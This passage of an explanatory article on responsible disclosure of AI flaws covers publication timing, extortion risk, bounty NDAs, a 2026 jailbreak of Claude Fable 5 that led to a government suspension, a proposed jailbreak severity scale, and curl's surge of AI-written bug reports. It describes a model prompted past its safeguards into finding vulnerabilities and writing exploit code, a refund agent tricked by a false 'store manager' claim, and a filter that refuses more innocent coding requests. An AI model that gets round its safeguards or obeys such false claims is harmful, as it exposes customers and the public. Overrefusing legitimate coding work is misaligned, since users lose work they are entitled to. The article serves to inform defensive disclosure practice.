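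If a tester publishes only results, readers have to trust the tester, and the company can deny everything. Giving the full text to an independent body such as the CERT Coordination Center solves most of this problem. Unlike other attacks, an attack in plain English can be repeated from a summary alone. For example, "The agent pays late refunds to anyone who claims to be a store manager" describes the flaw and also gives readers enough to exploit it. Until the shop fixes that flaw, the tester should write only that a false story worked.

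Immediate full release is hardest to justify for jailbreaks that help with weapons, since knowing the prompt doesn't help the public defend itself. It is easier to justify when a company has refused to act and customers can turn the affected feature off. Some researchers publish this way out of anger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite someone who recently published six Microsoft flaws, and treat the case as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or break their promises.

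For most agents, the best default seems to be setting a publication date in the first report, publishing the results and general method on that date, and withholding the exact text of the attack while other products remain exposed. Ninety days is generous for the shoe shop, which can stop its leak by having the order tool check who is logged in. A developer that has to retrain a model may need all ninety days. If there will never be a complete fix, the developer can use the time to limit the damage, for example by removing the agent's ability to send email.

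### Demanding payment for silence

A tester may ask whether a company pays for reports and may accept a reward, but can't offer to stay quiet in return for money. HackerOne's safe harbor and the Justice Department's policy both exclude people who do this, and it can be a crime even if the test was lawful. The CFAA has a separate extortion offense that covers demanding money while threatening to reveal information taken through unauthorized access, and it carries up to five years in prison.

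Besides the legal problem, demanding payment for silence undermines a tester's claim to good faith, which depends on wanting the flaw fixed. The payment doesn't fix anything. If the company pays, its customers stay exposed and unwarned, and if it refuses, the tester has threatened to expose them further.

Companies can be quick to suspect blackmail, as Eurostar was with Pen Test Partners. It's safer to leave money out of the first report and to say that the publication date doesn't depend on any reward.

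Companies themselves buy silence through bounties that require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons bars participants from discussing flaws without its consent, even after it has fixed them. The company offers the terms and nobody threatens anyone, so this isn't extortion, but the public can lose out in much the same way. It isn't clear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw, so testers should ask before signing. Anthropic's newer program for hacking-related jailbreaks is better on this point. It pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement, leaves researchers free to tell other vendors, and lets them publish once the timing is agreed.

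### The report that took two models offline

Governments have begun to act on jailbreak reports. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

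On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials, PBS reported. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed. It had no way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic had responded to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem and that the company had put keeping the product available ahead of safety, according to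 the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official saying something similar.

Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. That is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because a safeguard that outsiders get around within three days of release might have more serious flaws. Anthropic's first statement also didn't mention the exploit code, which can't have helped persuade officials who had heard about it.

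Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more innocent coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so an independent tester's report may reach White House officials who have never used the product. For that reason, it is worth adding a few lines that state plainly what the tester did *not* show.

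### A scale for jailbreaks

While the models were offline, Anthropic and the White House were working on a way to grade such flaws and guide any government response, according to a June 18 Politico report summarized in Newsquawk's *The White House and Anthropic are working on a framework*. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below.

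The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would probably be rated CJS-0.

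A technique that a trusted tester keeps confidential can score zero on the last item on the list, while one that anyone can find online gets full marks. Posting a working jailbreak therefore makes it more severe.

The scale has a weakness because it compares a jailbreak with the tools widely available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero. That makes sense for a well-known flaw. But if several companies release models with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, each can cite the others' models as widely available tools, and no single jailbreak will score high even though attackers have gained a great deal.

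So far the scale is a proposal from companies, and it covers only hacking. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed it but wrote that a shared standard was only beginning to emerge. They would also like someone other than the developer to do the grading. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. If such a process had existed in June, officials and Anthropic might at least have argued over the same evidence.

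### Too many reports

All of these proposals would bring in more reports, which somebody has to read. Curl, for example, is a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, and a small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it. The bug bounty it ran from April 2019 uncovered 87 real vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, which is good value at just over $1,100 each.

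Then people began sending in reports that language models had written and nobody had checked. More than 15% of submissions used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. He asked people to declare when they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. Banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026 because he thought people would have less incentive to make things up without the money.

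Poor reports did dry up for a while. But from about March, to Stenberg's surprise, good ones started to arrive, long and detailed, at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. Partway through one release cycle, the team had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. None of the flaws found in recent years was worse than medium severity, but each still needed a patch and a public notice.

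False reports could be a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary software, because they are harder to disprove. A programmer can often run the steps in a report on curl and see whether the bug appears. If someone claims that the refund agent leaks orders one time in ten, the shop needs 29 tries without a leak to be reasonably sure that it doesn't. If the share of real reports matched curl's in 2025, the shop would run more than 550 tries on false reports for each real flaw. FLARE-AI could add to the burden, because its form can send one bad report to a dozen companies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse it if it lacks proper access controls.

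Testers can use AI to help write a report, but they should have seen the flaw themselves and be able to answer questions about it. They should send a short, separate report for each flaw and suggest a fix if they can. Exact times help most, because the shop can look up the chat in its logs and see what its agent did without repeating the test.
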